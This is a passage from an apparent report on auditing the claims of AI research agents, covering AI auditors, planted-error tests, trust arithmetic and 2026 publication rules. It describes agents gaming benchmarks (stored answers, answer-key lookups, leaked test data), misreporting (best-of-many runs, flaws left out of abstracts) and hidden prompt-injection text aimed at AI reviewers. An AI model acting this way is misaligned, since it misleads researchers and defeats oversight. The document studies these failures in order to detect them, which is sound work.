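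Outside reviewers could compare the abridged trace with the original and report whether the cuts change the account of how the agent reached its result. They could also confirm that the published prompts are complete, count the human messages, list the papers the agent opened, and find out how many other problems it had tried. The answers would fit in a page or two, and reviewers could publish them without quoting any of the reasoning. A company could also publish a hash of the full log on the day of the announcement, so that reviewers who saw the log a year later could check that nobody had altered it since. The hash wouldn't show that the log was complete when it was hashed.

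Someone can read the 9,574-word chemistry trace in under an hour, but nobody will read the full log of Anthropic's search, which used 215.6 million tokens, an average of about 227,000 per session. Reviewers of the ART claim would do better to start with the research brief, the session in which an agent saw the repeats, and the 19 reports, and then search the other sessions for human messages and earlier mentions of the same enzymes.

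Interest in this kind of access is growing. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens its numbers as the checks take shape* that more than 100 researchers published a letter in September 2026 on the conditions that independent evaluators of AI companies must meet. Evaluators who already have access to a company's records could examine a discovery's history with little extra work, but they would need specialists to judge whether an idea was new.

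OpenAI already had suitable reviewers for the unit distance disproof in the mathematicians with whom it had privately shared the proof before the announcement. It could have shown them the full trace on the same terms, and they could have said publicly whether the uncredited papers appeared in it.

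## Using AI systems as auditors

Outside reviewers who get access to a full log still have to read it. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks drawn from published papers. The 800 runs averaged 92 steps each, and each could produce code, data, logs and a report. Three experts labelled the failures in 50 of the runs. Labelling all 800 by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers built an AI judge to label them.

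Many people who rely on agents will face the same choice. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

AI auditors are also good at finding dull errors. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, gives an example from the social scientist Carlisle Rainey. A researcher writes N(0, 2), meaning a normal distribution with a variance of 2, but the software reads the 2 as a standard deviation, which makes the variance 4. Human reviewers routinely miss errors like this, and Rainey argues that researchers should at least use coding agents to look for them.

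### What to give the auditor

An AI auditor needs the files behind the report, permission to run code, and a fixed list of questions. The auditor that Luo and colleagues tested did barely better than guessing until they also gave it the logs and code.

Fei and colleagues compared two judges on the 50 runs that experts had labelled. The first was a model that received only the transcript and gave its verdict in a single response. It found 63.5% of the failures the experts had found, and 70.2% of its findings were correct. The second could open every file and run code, and it worked through a fixed list of questions. It found 80.7% of the experts' failures, and 85.4% of its findings were correct.

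The researchers credit the improvement to the files, but the better judge also had the list of questions and a program that sent back thin audits. The comparison can't show how much each of the three helped. The experts had used the same 50 runs to refine the list of failures, so the judge may do worse on new runs.

The list itself is worth copying. It covers each stage of the research, from the hypothesis to the agent's review of its own report. The judge must support every problem it reports with a log line, file name, piece of code or exact number, which makes the audit much quicker for a person to check.

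One of the 800 runs shows why the auditor should follow what the code does when it runs. The task was to search many possible settings of a quantum error-correction scheme for the one with the fewest errors. The agent's program contained a real search, but it returned a stored answer unless someone turned the search on with a particular option. An auditor that only checked for search code would have passed the program.

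An auditor that can run code can also overwrite the evidence. *DiscoveryAgent* describes a research system with two kinds of auditor, neither of which can change the original files. One can only read and search files. The other can rerun analyses and saves its own work in a separate folder.

### How much an organised record helps

DiscoveryAgent's developers tested whether an auditor does better with a well-organised record. Their system saves a checkpoint after every query, with the question, result, agents' conversations and settings, and keeps a version history of the code. They compared it with Kosmos and with an ordinary coding agent, which left a folder of logs, code and figures. All three had built programs to classify stars whose brightness varies.

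The researchers took 50 claims from each agent's final report and had Claude models corrupt 25 of them. Some corruptions changed a number or a sample size, while others removed a caveat or described a validation that never happened. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. GPT-5.6 models, which come from a different developer than Claude, then audited the claims.

The researchers scored the audits by F1, which reaches 1 only if the auditor catches every error without a false alarm. These are the scores that the *DiscoveryAgent* paper gives for the strongest auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

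| What the auditor received | F1 |
|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent's report and checkpoints | 0.965 |
| DiscoveryAgent's report alone | 0.268 |
| The coding agent's report alone | 0.315 |
| Kosmos's report alone | 0.135 |

An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditors without records must have missed most of the errors. An auditor that scored 0.268 caught only four or five of the 25 errors, if at least half of its flags were correct.

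With the full records of Kosmos and the coding agent, the auditors did better than with the reports alone but worse than with DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints. The records usually contained the evidence, but it was hard to find. One corrupted claim about the Kosmos run changed the share of data available in one colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the dataset summary didn't give the true value and only pointed to another file that did. Another planted error removed the coding agent's warning that it had reused its validation set. All three auditors who could have caught this missed it, because the evidence was scattered across several experiments.

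This is good evidence that how a record is organised matters, and weaker support for DiscoveryAgent's particular design. The same people designed the checkpoints and the test, which used one research task. A planted error is also easier to catch than many natural ones, because the correct value is still in the files. If the agent had computed a number wrongly in the first place, the record and the report would agree.

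The researchers also tested whether an AI auditor helps people find errors. They planted 36 errors in a paper an agent had produced, leaving out any that were very easy or nearly impossible to find. Eight reviewers had an hour each. Four got the paper and the code and could not use AI. The other four also got the checkpoints and an AI auditor. The reviewers with the auditor found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for those without AI.

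That is 14 times as many, but still less than a tenth of the 36. The groups were tiny, and the same people got both the auditor and the checkpoints, so the experiment can't separate the benefits of the two.

The auditors also found errors that nobody had planted. One traced a suspicious set of predictions to test data that the agent had downloaded against instructions, and identified the round when this happened. The researchers went back to the previous checkpoint, blocked the download and resumed from there. In a genetics project, an auditor found that the agent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names. This put every gene beginning with "CD" into one family, although many are unrelated.

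### What 936 agents found in each other's work

For twelve weeks in the second half of 2026, 936 agents from 35 laboratories posted studies to a shared server and reviewed one another's work. The company alphaXiv, which runs a platform for discussing scientific papers, led the experiment. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a ledger in which the agents linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Agents recomputed headline findings from those files and reproduced every claim they tested.

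A ledger like this deals well with misattributed numbers, but it can't show whether the script that wrote a file was sound. One laboratory set up a journal with an agent as editor and other agents as referees, which read only the text of each paper. When a credit outage stopped the referees, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious fault in each, though the numbers in all three papers could have matched their files. One program checked its answers by looking them up in the answer key, one gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

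Soon after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, the reported accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

The text-only referees cost $52.65 for 1,408 reviews, or under four cents each. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those openly disclosed the limitation. As the agent editor put it, such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Their objections therefore did little to distinguish a faulty paper from a repaired one.

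The referees' criticisms were more useful as a list of things to test. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran these on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Nobody could have known which of the major criticisms would do so without running the scripts.

The agents were weakest at interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed, which is a mistake because the study may have been too small to detect one. Some agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and described the result as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

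The experiment's best-known result depends on AI judges. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans. Maier explains that two Gemini models gave these ratings after reading only the papers' text. In the same project, the researchers tested 21 text-only judges, and all of them failed a simple check involving text with scrambled words. The Gemini judges may or may not have been among them, but any judge that sees only the text can reward careful wording without being able to tell whether the experiment was careful.

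### When agents review themselves

In the first laboratory to join, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all and often within hours. By contrast, Fei and colleagues found that in 82.5% of their runs, the agent identified a serious flaw while reviewing its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged.

In one of these runs, the agent compared a simple model with a neural network at predicting a building's heating and cooling load. The network had barely learned anything, which made it easy to beat. The agent wrote in its review section that the headline finding was "therefore uninterpretable", but the abstract still opened with the simple model's 22.4% lower error and didn't mention the problem.

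The two rates measure different things, so they don't conflict. But in the 936-agent experiment, corrections were public and negative results came to earn the same credit as positive ones, which may have made agents more willing to correct themselves. As a more direct remedy, Fei and colleagues suggest that the software refuse a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. A laboratory can apply the same rule to an outside auditor's findings.

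### Two wrong verdicts

A high score from an automatic judge can hide a change of method. In another run from Fei and colleagues' study, an agent was given a question about trade. It found the original paper, which used a standard index of how specialised a country is in exporting certain goods, and called its approach "a well-defined, replicable design". The agent then used China's share of the value added in different industries instead, with a different statistical test. The benchmark's scoring gave it full marks on every measure because its conclusion pointed in the right direction. Only an examination of the whole run revealed the switch.

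An AI auditor can also report a problem where there is none. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference where AI agents were both the main authors and the reviewers. Claude Code audited the code of one submission, a study of whether AI reviewers accept made-up papers. Its *Code Audit Report* (Agents4Science, 14 October 2025) listed the use of "gpt-5", "gpt-4.1", "o3" and "o4-mini" as a critical problem because Claude Code believed these models did not exist. OpenAI had released all four by then.

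The auditor wrote that the names did not exist "as of January 2025", so it was probably relying on its training instead of looking them up. It advised the human reviewers to ask whether the names were typos. It also rated the lack of API keys, which work like passwords, as a high-impact problem, while admitting that authors are expected to remove them.

But the same audit correctly raised the important problem that the submission contained no experimental results, only a link to an anonymous website whose contents could change or disappear. The overall verdict of "HIGH" risk combined this problem with the false alarm about the models, so a reader who saw only the verdict could not have separated them. An AI auditor should therefore look up any fact that could have changed since its training, and readers should judge each of its findings separately.

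### When a second auditor helps

A second auditor helps much more when its mistakes are independent of the first's. Suppose each misses 20 of 100 errors. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about four of the same errors. But if there are 15 errors that neither can recognise, both will miss about 15, and the second auditor will catch only about five that the first missed.

Models from the same developer are especially likely to share such blind spots. About two-thirds of the 936 agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model families missed the same things. Torres describes a similar problem in a protein design competition. One team gave an agent the separate job of reviewing the others' work, which helped, but the reviewer shared some of the other agents' assumptions. If the leaf agent treats different file names as proof that there are no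 duplicate photographs, an auditor built on the same model may well accept that reasoning.

Language models that act as judges also tend to favour their own output, which is a good reason not to use the model that wrote a report as its only auditor.

An auditor from another developer reduces both problems. In the FabScore test, Codex caught many real fabrications that Claude Code had missed, but it also raised more false alarms. Auditors from different developers can also disagree about a whole paper, as Claude and GPT-6 Astra did on some submissions to *Into the Unknown*. These disagreements are useful because they show a person where to look, and a majority vote would hide them.

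Adding an auditor model from a second developer won't help if both auditors lack the same evidence. For example, two models that read only the leaf report will both miss the cardboard. A web search would have been a better safeguard against the mistake about OpenAI's models, since another model of the same age might not have known the names either.

The second auditor should also reach its verdict before it sees the first one's. Newsroom America carried a report in December 2026 that nine AI systems, after reading reviews written by other AI systems, had all recommended a paper that a conference rejected. This is only one paper, and conferences sometimes reject good work. But nine verdicts that depend on the same reviews are much weaker evidence than nine separate examinations.

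Someone may also deliberately try to influence an auditor. Torres reports that the researcher Nick Brown found hidden text in the figures of published papers, with instructions for AI reviewers to assess the papers positively. Using several models is only a partial defence, because the same text could work on all of them. The auditor should be told to treat nothing in the audited files as an instruction, and a person should search the files for text addressed to a reviewer.

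### Testing the auditor with planted errors

Before relying on an auditor, a laboratory can measure how many errors the auditor misses by planting different kinds of errors in a copy of a report that people have already checked carefully. For the leaf report, these might be a score from the wrong run, a claim of five training runs instead of one, and a missing mention of the extra passes. A person or a different model should plant the errors, and the auditor shouldn't be told how many there are.

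The auditor then examines both versions to measure how many errors it catches in the corrupted one and how often it raises a false alarm on the clean one. A version that openly admits a weakness is also worth including, because such admissions confused the referees in the 936-agent experiment.

A small test gives a rough estimate of the auditor's detection rate. If the auditor catches 16 of 20 planted errors, its true rate for errors of that kind could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. It will probably do worse on natural errors, especially those that leave no correct value in the files. The laboratory should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the format of the logs.

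People should also check a random sample of the claims the auditor passed, because checking only the claims it flagged can reveal false alarms but not errors it missed. If an auditor passes 180 claims and a person checks 30 of them and finds nothing wrong, about 15 of the 180 could still be wrong without making that result surprising. A person should therefore also check the few claims that the main conclusion depends on, whether or not they are in the sample.

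How much a pass should raise confidence in a paper depends on the auditor's error rates. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a paper has a serious flaw. If the auditor catches 80% of such flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound papers, a pass lowers that chance to about 9%. The text-only referees objected to 11 of 16 faulty drafts and 10 of 16 repaired ones. At those rates, a pass would lower the chance only to about 26%.

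A pass also covers only what the auditor examined. The audit should list the claims it checked, the files it opened, the code it ran and anything it couldn't settle, so that a claim it couldn't check because of a missing file isn't counted as passed. If the auditor confirmed only that the leaf report matched its log and code, the classifier still needs testing on leaves without the cardboard.

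## Deciding whether to accept the claim

After an audit, someone still has to decide what to do about the claim. It helps if they write down, before opening any records, exactly what the agent claims and what they would do if it were true. A grower who wants a better leaf classifier may not care why the new one works, but a company that plans to sell texture filters will.

### Evidence for each kind of claim

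| Kind of claim | Evidence that usually suffices | What the log adds | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A formal proof that Lean accepts, and a person's confirmation that the formal statement matches the paper | How many other problems the model failed to solve | Whether the result is new, and whether anyone understands it |
| Self-checking computation | The answer itself, such as two factors that anyone can multiply | How long the work took and what it cost | Whether the method works on harder cases |
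| Benchmark gain | Fresh runs of the old and new methods on held-out data, scored by code that someone has checked | The number of attempts, and any shortcut the agent took | The cause, until someone does an ablation |
| Data analysis | An independent reanalysis, and the same finding in data from elsewhere | Which cases the agent excluded and which other analyses it tried | Whether one thing causes the other |
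| Laboratory finding | A repeat by a second laboratory with its own materials | How many candidates the agent proposed | Whether an effect in a dish also occurs in patients |
| Claim of autonomy | Every prompt and human message, and a complete log that an outsider has examined | Most of the evidence | What the model had learned in training |

A reader can accept a proof or the factors of a number without opening the log, but needs the log to judge a claim that the agent worked autonomously. Even a perfect log isn't enough to establish a benchmark gain, a conclusion from data or a laboratory finding. The log is still worth reading first in these cases, because it can expose a fault before anyone runs a new experiment.

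Announcements often combine several kinds of claim, and a reader can judge each one separately. With the NIST seeds, for example, a reader can accept the recipe and suspend judgement on how quickly Claude found it.

### A 1.2-point gain, from start to finish

In this example, where the case and all its figures are invented, the leaf laboratory dealt with the cardboard by collecting new photographs on plain white backgrounds. It then asks an agent to improve the classifier again, and the agent reports that correcting the photographs' colours raises accuracy from 84.0% to 85.2%. The worklog lists six methods with one score each. The execution log shows 40 runs. Random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The laboratory has also kept back 10,000 photographs from other growers that the agent has not seen.

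The laboratory does the cheapest checks first:

| Check | Time | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Trace both numbers to their runs | 10 minutes | 85.2% comes from run 31 alone, while 84.0% is the average of three runs |
| List every run and compare the list with the worklog | 30 minutes | Three runs of the old classifier, four crashes without a score, and 33 scored attempts at eight methods |
| Compare the stated method with the code | 1 hour | The script corrects the colours, but it also uses larger versions of the photographs |
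| Train the old and new classifiers ten times each with fresh seeds, and score them on the held-out photographs | 13 hours of computing | Old classifier 83.1%, new classifier 83.8% |
| Train ten more with larger photographs and no colour correction | 7 hours of computing | 83.7% |

The laboratory traced the numbers and found that the comparison was unfair, because the agent had compared its best single run with an average. If no run had produced 85.2%, the laboratory would have stopped and asked the agent's operators where the number came from.

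The list of runs matters more. Each of the worklog's six entries is true, but each gives only the best score for its method, and the agent left out two methods that did badly. If none of the methods had any effect, the best of six attempts would show a gain of 1.2 points or more about 5% of the time, and the best of 33 would do so about 24% of the time. After 40 minutes, the laboratory knows that the report doesn't establish the gain, but the gain could still be real, so it would be wrong to reject the method at this point.

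The laboratory reads the code before it retrains anything. If the script had never applied the colour correction, 13 hours of computing would have tested a different method. The laboratory also saves the held-out photographs until the records are in order, so it doesn't use up the test on a version the agent will have to redo.

The fresh runs give a gain of 0.7 points with a standard error of 0.25, so the true gain probably lies between 0.2 and 1.2 points. The agent's figure is at the top of that range. Larger photographs account for 0.6 of the 0.7 points, and the remaining 0.1 is too small to distinguish from zero. The laboratory therefore accepts that the new script improves the classifier by roughly 0.7 points, but not that colour correction is the reason.

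The review can stop there because the reasoning trace wouldn't change the verdict on the classifier. The trace might explain why the agent left out two methods, which would matter to someone deciding whether to use this agent again.

With a different purpose, the laboratory would have stopped checking at a different point. If it had only wanted to use the classifier from run 31, it could have skipped the retraining and spent a few minutes scoring that classifier and the old one on the held-out photographs. This would have tested one trained classifier and given little evidence about the method. To publish a paper on colour correction, the laboratory would have needed the last check in the table, and the result would have ruled out the paper.

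### Between accepting and rejecting

Accepting a result without its explanation is reasonable as long as the reader uses it under the conditions in which it was tested. Mathematicians now face a similar choice with formally verified proofs. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results Lean has verified, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows such a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

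That is a sensible division. Someone can build on a verified theorem without understanding its proof, just as an engineer can use a table of integrals without deriving them. But without understanding the proof, they probably can't say which related statements are also true.

Provisional acceptance suits decisions that are easy to reverse. The leaf laboratory could use the new classifier for one season while still running the old one, and decide in advance to switch back if the new one does worse on next year's leaves. Without such a condition, provisional acceptance tends to become permanent, because nobody has a reason to re-examine the claim.

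When evidence is missing, the reader should ask for specific records, such as "the output of run 31 and the list of all 40 runs." Such a request is easy to answer, and a refusal is informative. A request for "more detail" may just produce more text from the agent. If the records no longer exist, the claim stays unverified until somebody repeats the experiment.

A reader has reason to reject the claim when the records contradict something the conclusion depends on, or when a good independent test fails, but should reject only what the evidence rules out. If the fresh runs had shown a gain of zero with the same standard error, the laboratory could have ruled out a gain of 1.2 points but not one of 0.4. When the records contradict one of the agent's statements, the reader also has reason to check the others more closely, since the same cause may have affected several of them.

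### How much a passed audit should move a reader

Suppose that 20% of agents' claims are unsound, and that an audit catches 60% of the unsound claims and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. These rates are assumptions chosen for the example. Of 1,000 claims, 200 are unsound and 80 of those pass. Of the 800 sound claims, 760 pass. So 80 of the 840 claims that pass are unsound, or about 9.5%:

P(unsound | pass) = (0.20 × 0.40) ÷ (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095

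The audit has halved the risk, but a claim that passes still has a 9.5% chance of being unsound. If a conclusion depends on ten such claims and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.905^10, or about 37%.

A second kind of check can help a lot. The last row of this table shows the effect of adding a held-out test, assuming it catches 80% of the unsound claims that passed the audit and wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones.

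| Stage (all rates assumed) | Unsound claims left | Sound claims left | Chance that a claim is unsound | Chance that ten are all sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 200 | 800 | 20% | 11% |
| After passing the audit | 80 | 760 | 9.5% | 37% |
| After also passing a held-out test | 16 | 722 | 2.2% | 80% |

How far to trust a claim that passes the audit depends as much on how often the agent's claims are unsound to begin with as on the audit. FabScore found far more fabrication in some groups of papers than in others, so no single rate fits all agents. If half of an agent's claims were unsound, about 30% of the claims that passed the same audit would still be unsound. The 60% figure also has to allow for faults that the records may not reveal, such as the grey cardboard.

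Ten claims from one agent are rarely independent, because they may rely on the same script or photographs. In the extreme case, one wrong claim means all ten are wrong, and the chance that all are sound is about 90%, instead of the 37% it would be if they were independent. It is therefore worth finding out what the claims share and checking that first.

### Matching the effort to the cost of a mistake

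Suppose a held-out test would cost the leaf laboratory $1,500 in new photographs, and the claim has passed the audit, leaving a 9.5% risk that it is unsound. If the laboratory only uses the classifier to sort its archive, a mistake might cost $2,000 in repeated work. The expected loss is $190, so the test isn't worth buying. If a grower will destroy plants that the classifier marks as diseased, a mistake might cost $200,000, and the expected loss is about $19,000. A test that catches 80% of unsound claims would save about $15,200 of that. These figures are also assumed, and they leave out what the grower would lose if the test wrongly failed a good classifier.

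Wrongly rejecting a claim can do more harm than wrongly accepting it. If an agent reports a plausible attack on an encryption system that banks use, the banks would be sensible to start planning a replacement before anyone has confirmed the attack, even if they don't yet accept the claim.

### What journals, conferences and funders required in 2026

Most publication rules in 2026 required authors to describe their use of AI and take responsibility for it, but did much less to secure the records that readers need.

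Under journal rules that Elsevier updated in August, authors who use AI in the design, analysis or interpretation of a study must describe this in the methods section "in a reproducible way" (Zhang, 2026, *Updated generative AI policies for journals*). Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* calls for tool versions, dates of use and prompts, and prohibits uses of AI that produce unverifiable outputs. The *American Journal of Political Science* requires authors to name the exact model version and state who reviewed its output. Reiter and Berinsky (2026) warn in *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* that a label such as "ChatGPT" is not enough.

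The machine learning conference ICLR requires every paper to include a section on AI use. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose whether AI implemented methods or interpreted results, and treats a substantial falsehood produced by a model as the authors' own ethics violation. The policy only recommends disclosing that AI wrote or edited code, although it is hard to see how an agent could implement a method without writing code. It doesn't ask for logs, and readers can't check the statement in ICLR's sample text that "We have reviewed all AI-assisted work".

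Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure rules at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences. Four major computer science societies also have rules, but none specifies which details a disclosure must contain. The 109 computer scientists they surveyed thought disclosure mattered more for research design and analysis than for writing. In 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences, authors most often disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code. No declaration of responsibility for the AI-assisted work appeared in 98% of the statements at one conference and 77% at the other.

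Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) reports that 74% of the researchers it surveyed were unclear about when to disclose AI use. But even when the disclosure is clear, readers learn only that an agent ran the experiments, and they still have no evidence that the experiments took place as described.

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, can suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output. According to CERN Courier (2026), the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. This rule catches carelessness visible in the text, but it would not catch a tidy paper that reports only the best of 33 attempts.

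American funding rules give researchers a stronger reason to keep logs. In August 2026 the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the Public Health Service, published guidance on how the existing rules apply to generative AI. According to the University of Arizona's summary, *Generative AI in Research*, if researchers use AI to produce or process data and then fail to disclose this or misdescribe it, that may count as evidence that they fabricated or falsified the data. Disclosure helps researchers' defence but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. If a generative AI tool altered the data, they have to prove that this was an honest error.

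A misconduct finding requires that someone acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A researcher who published the leaf agent's five invented training runs without opening the log could well face a charge of recklessness. The University of Arizona advises its researchers to keep copies of all their chat logs in case someone questions the work, but this is one university's advice, and it concerns keeping logs rather than publishing them. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), which it revised in October, are explicitly non-binding and leave accountability with researchers and their institutions.

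*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) comes closest to recommending what a reader needs. A group of mathematicians published it a week before OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts. They had surveyed colleagues after OpenAI announced that it had many results but gave no details, and they received more than 600 replies. The paper recommends that a company release the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. The company should also explain how it chose the problems and report how many problems of comparable difficulty the model tried and failed to solve. These recommendations are not binding, and no journal rule described above requires the number of failures.

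### Who does the checking

A referee may need days to check a paper that an agent can write in hours. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist who helped select papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, received 42 submissions to review. Kretschmer (2026) writes in *On AI Disclosures* that at least 12 of them were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. Experts gave one of these positive scores after reading its polished opening pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. Another came from people who admitted that they had never read it and were testing whether it could get past referees.

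SODA required disclosure, but Kretschmer considers the rule too vague to have been useful. Authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and few honest authors gave enough detail to help a referee. He still wants disclosure to be mandatory, but in much more detail. That would probably help with honest authors, but people who submit papers they haven't read have little reason to describe their methods truthfully.

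Another response is to limit the number of papers. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that the preprint server received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and that these generated almost 9,000 support tickets. From 1 October, the server limited each person to two submissions a month. Avasthi (2026) objects that this ties the pace of science to volunteer moderators' time, even when researchers with good tools can produce sound work faster. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that co-authors can get around the limit by taking turns, because it applies only to the person who submits. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that 42,000 papers arrived in October.

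In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that human attention is the resource running out. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. They now call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" because it adds proofs faster than people can absorb them. This is a strong argument about whether people understand the proofs but a weaker one about whether the proofs are correct, since a proof that Lean accepts doesn't become doubtful because few people have read it. No program can certify an experimental result, so the shortage of attention does limit how many experimental claims anyone can responsibly accept.

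Requiring logs would shift some of the work to authors, who could do it with fairly little effort. The software around an agent can save the log automatically, though someone may have to remove patients' details or passwords before sharing it. Reviewers would have more work than authors if they had to read the whole log. The leaf laboratory spent an hour and 40 minutes on its three checks of the records. At that rate, 42 papers would take 70 hours.

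AI auditors could do much of that reading, but some confidentiality rules prevent it. The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science forbids referees to share any part of a manuscript with an AI system (*Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors*, 2026). The European Research Council doesn't let reviewers use AI to assess the merit of a proposal, even when the model runs on their own computer (*The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, 2026). Springer Nature allows reviewers some help from secure or approved tools but leaves the judgement to the reviewers. A venue that wants logs will probably need to make a similar exception or run its own auditor on its own machines.

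A journal could start by requiring authors to deposit the full log, a list of every run, and a link from each headline number to the run that produced it. Referees would then trace only the numbers that the main conclusion depends on. At ten minutes a paper, this would take seven hours for 42 papers. The journal could reserve full audits for papers that fail this check and papers where a mistake could hurt someone, such as those proposing a treatment.
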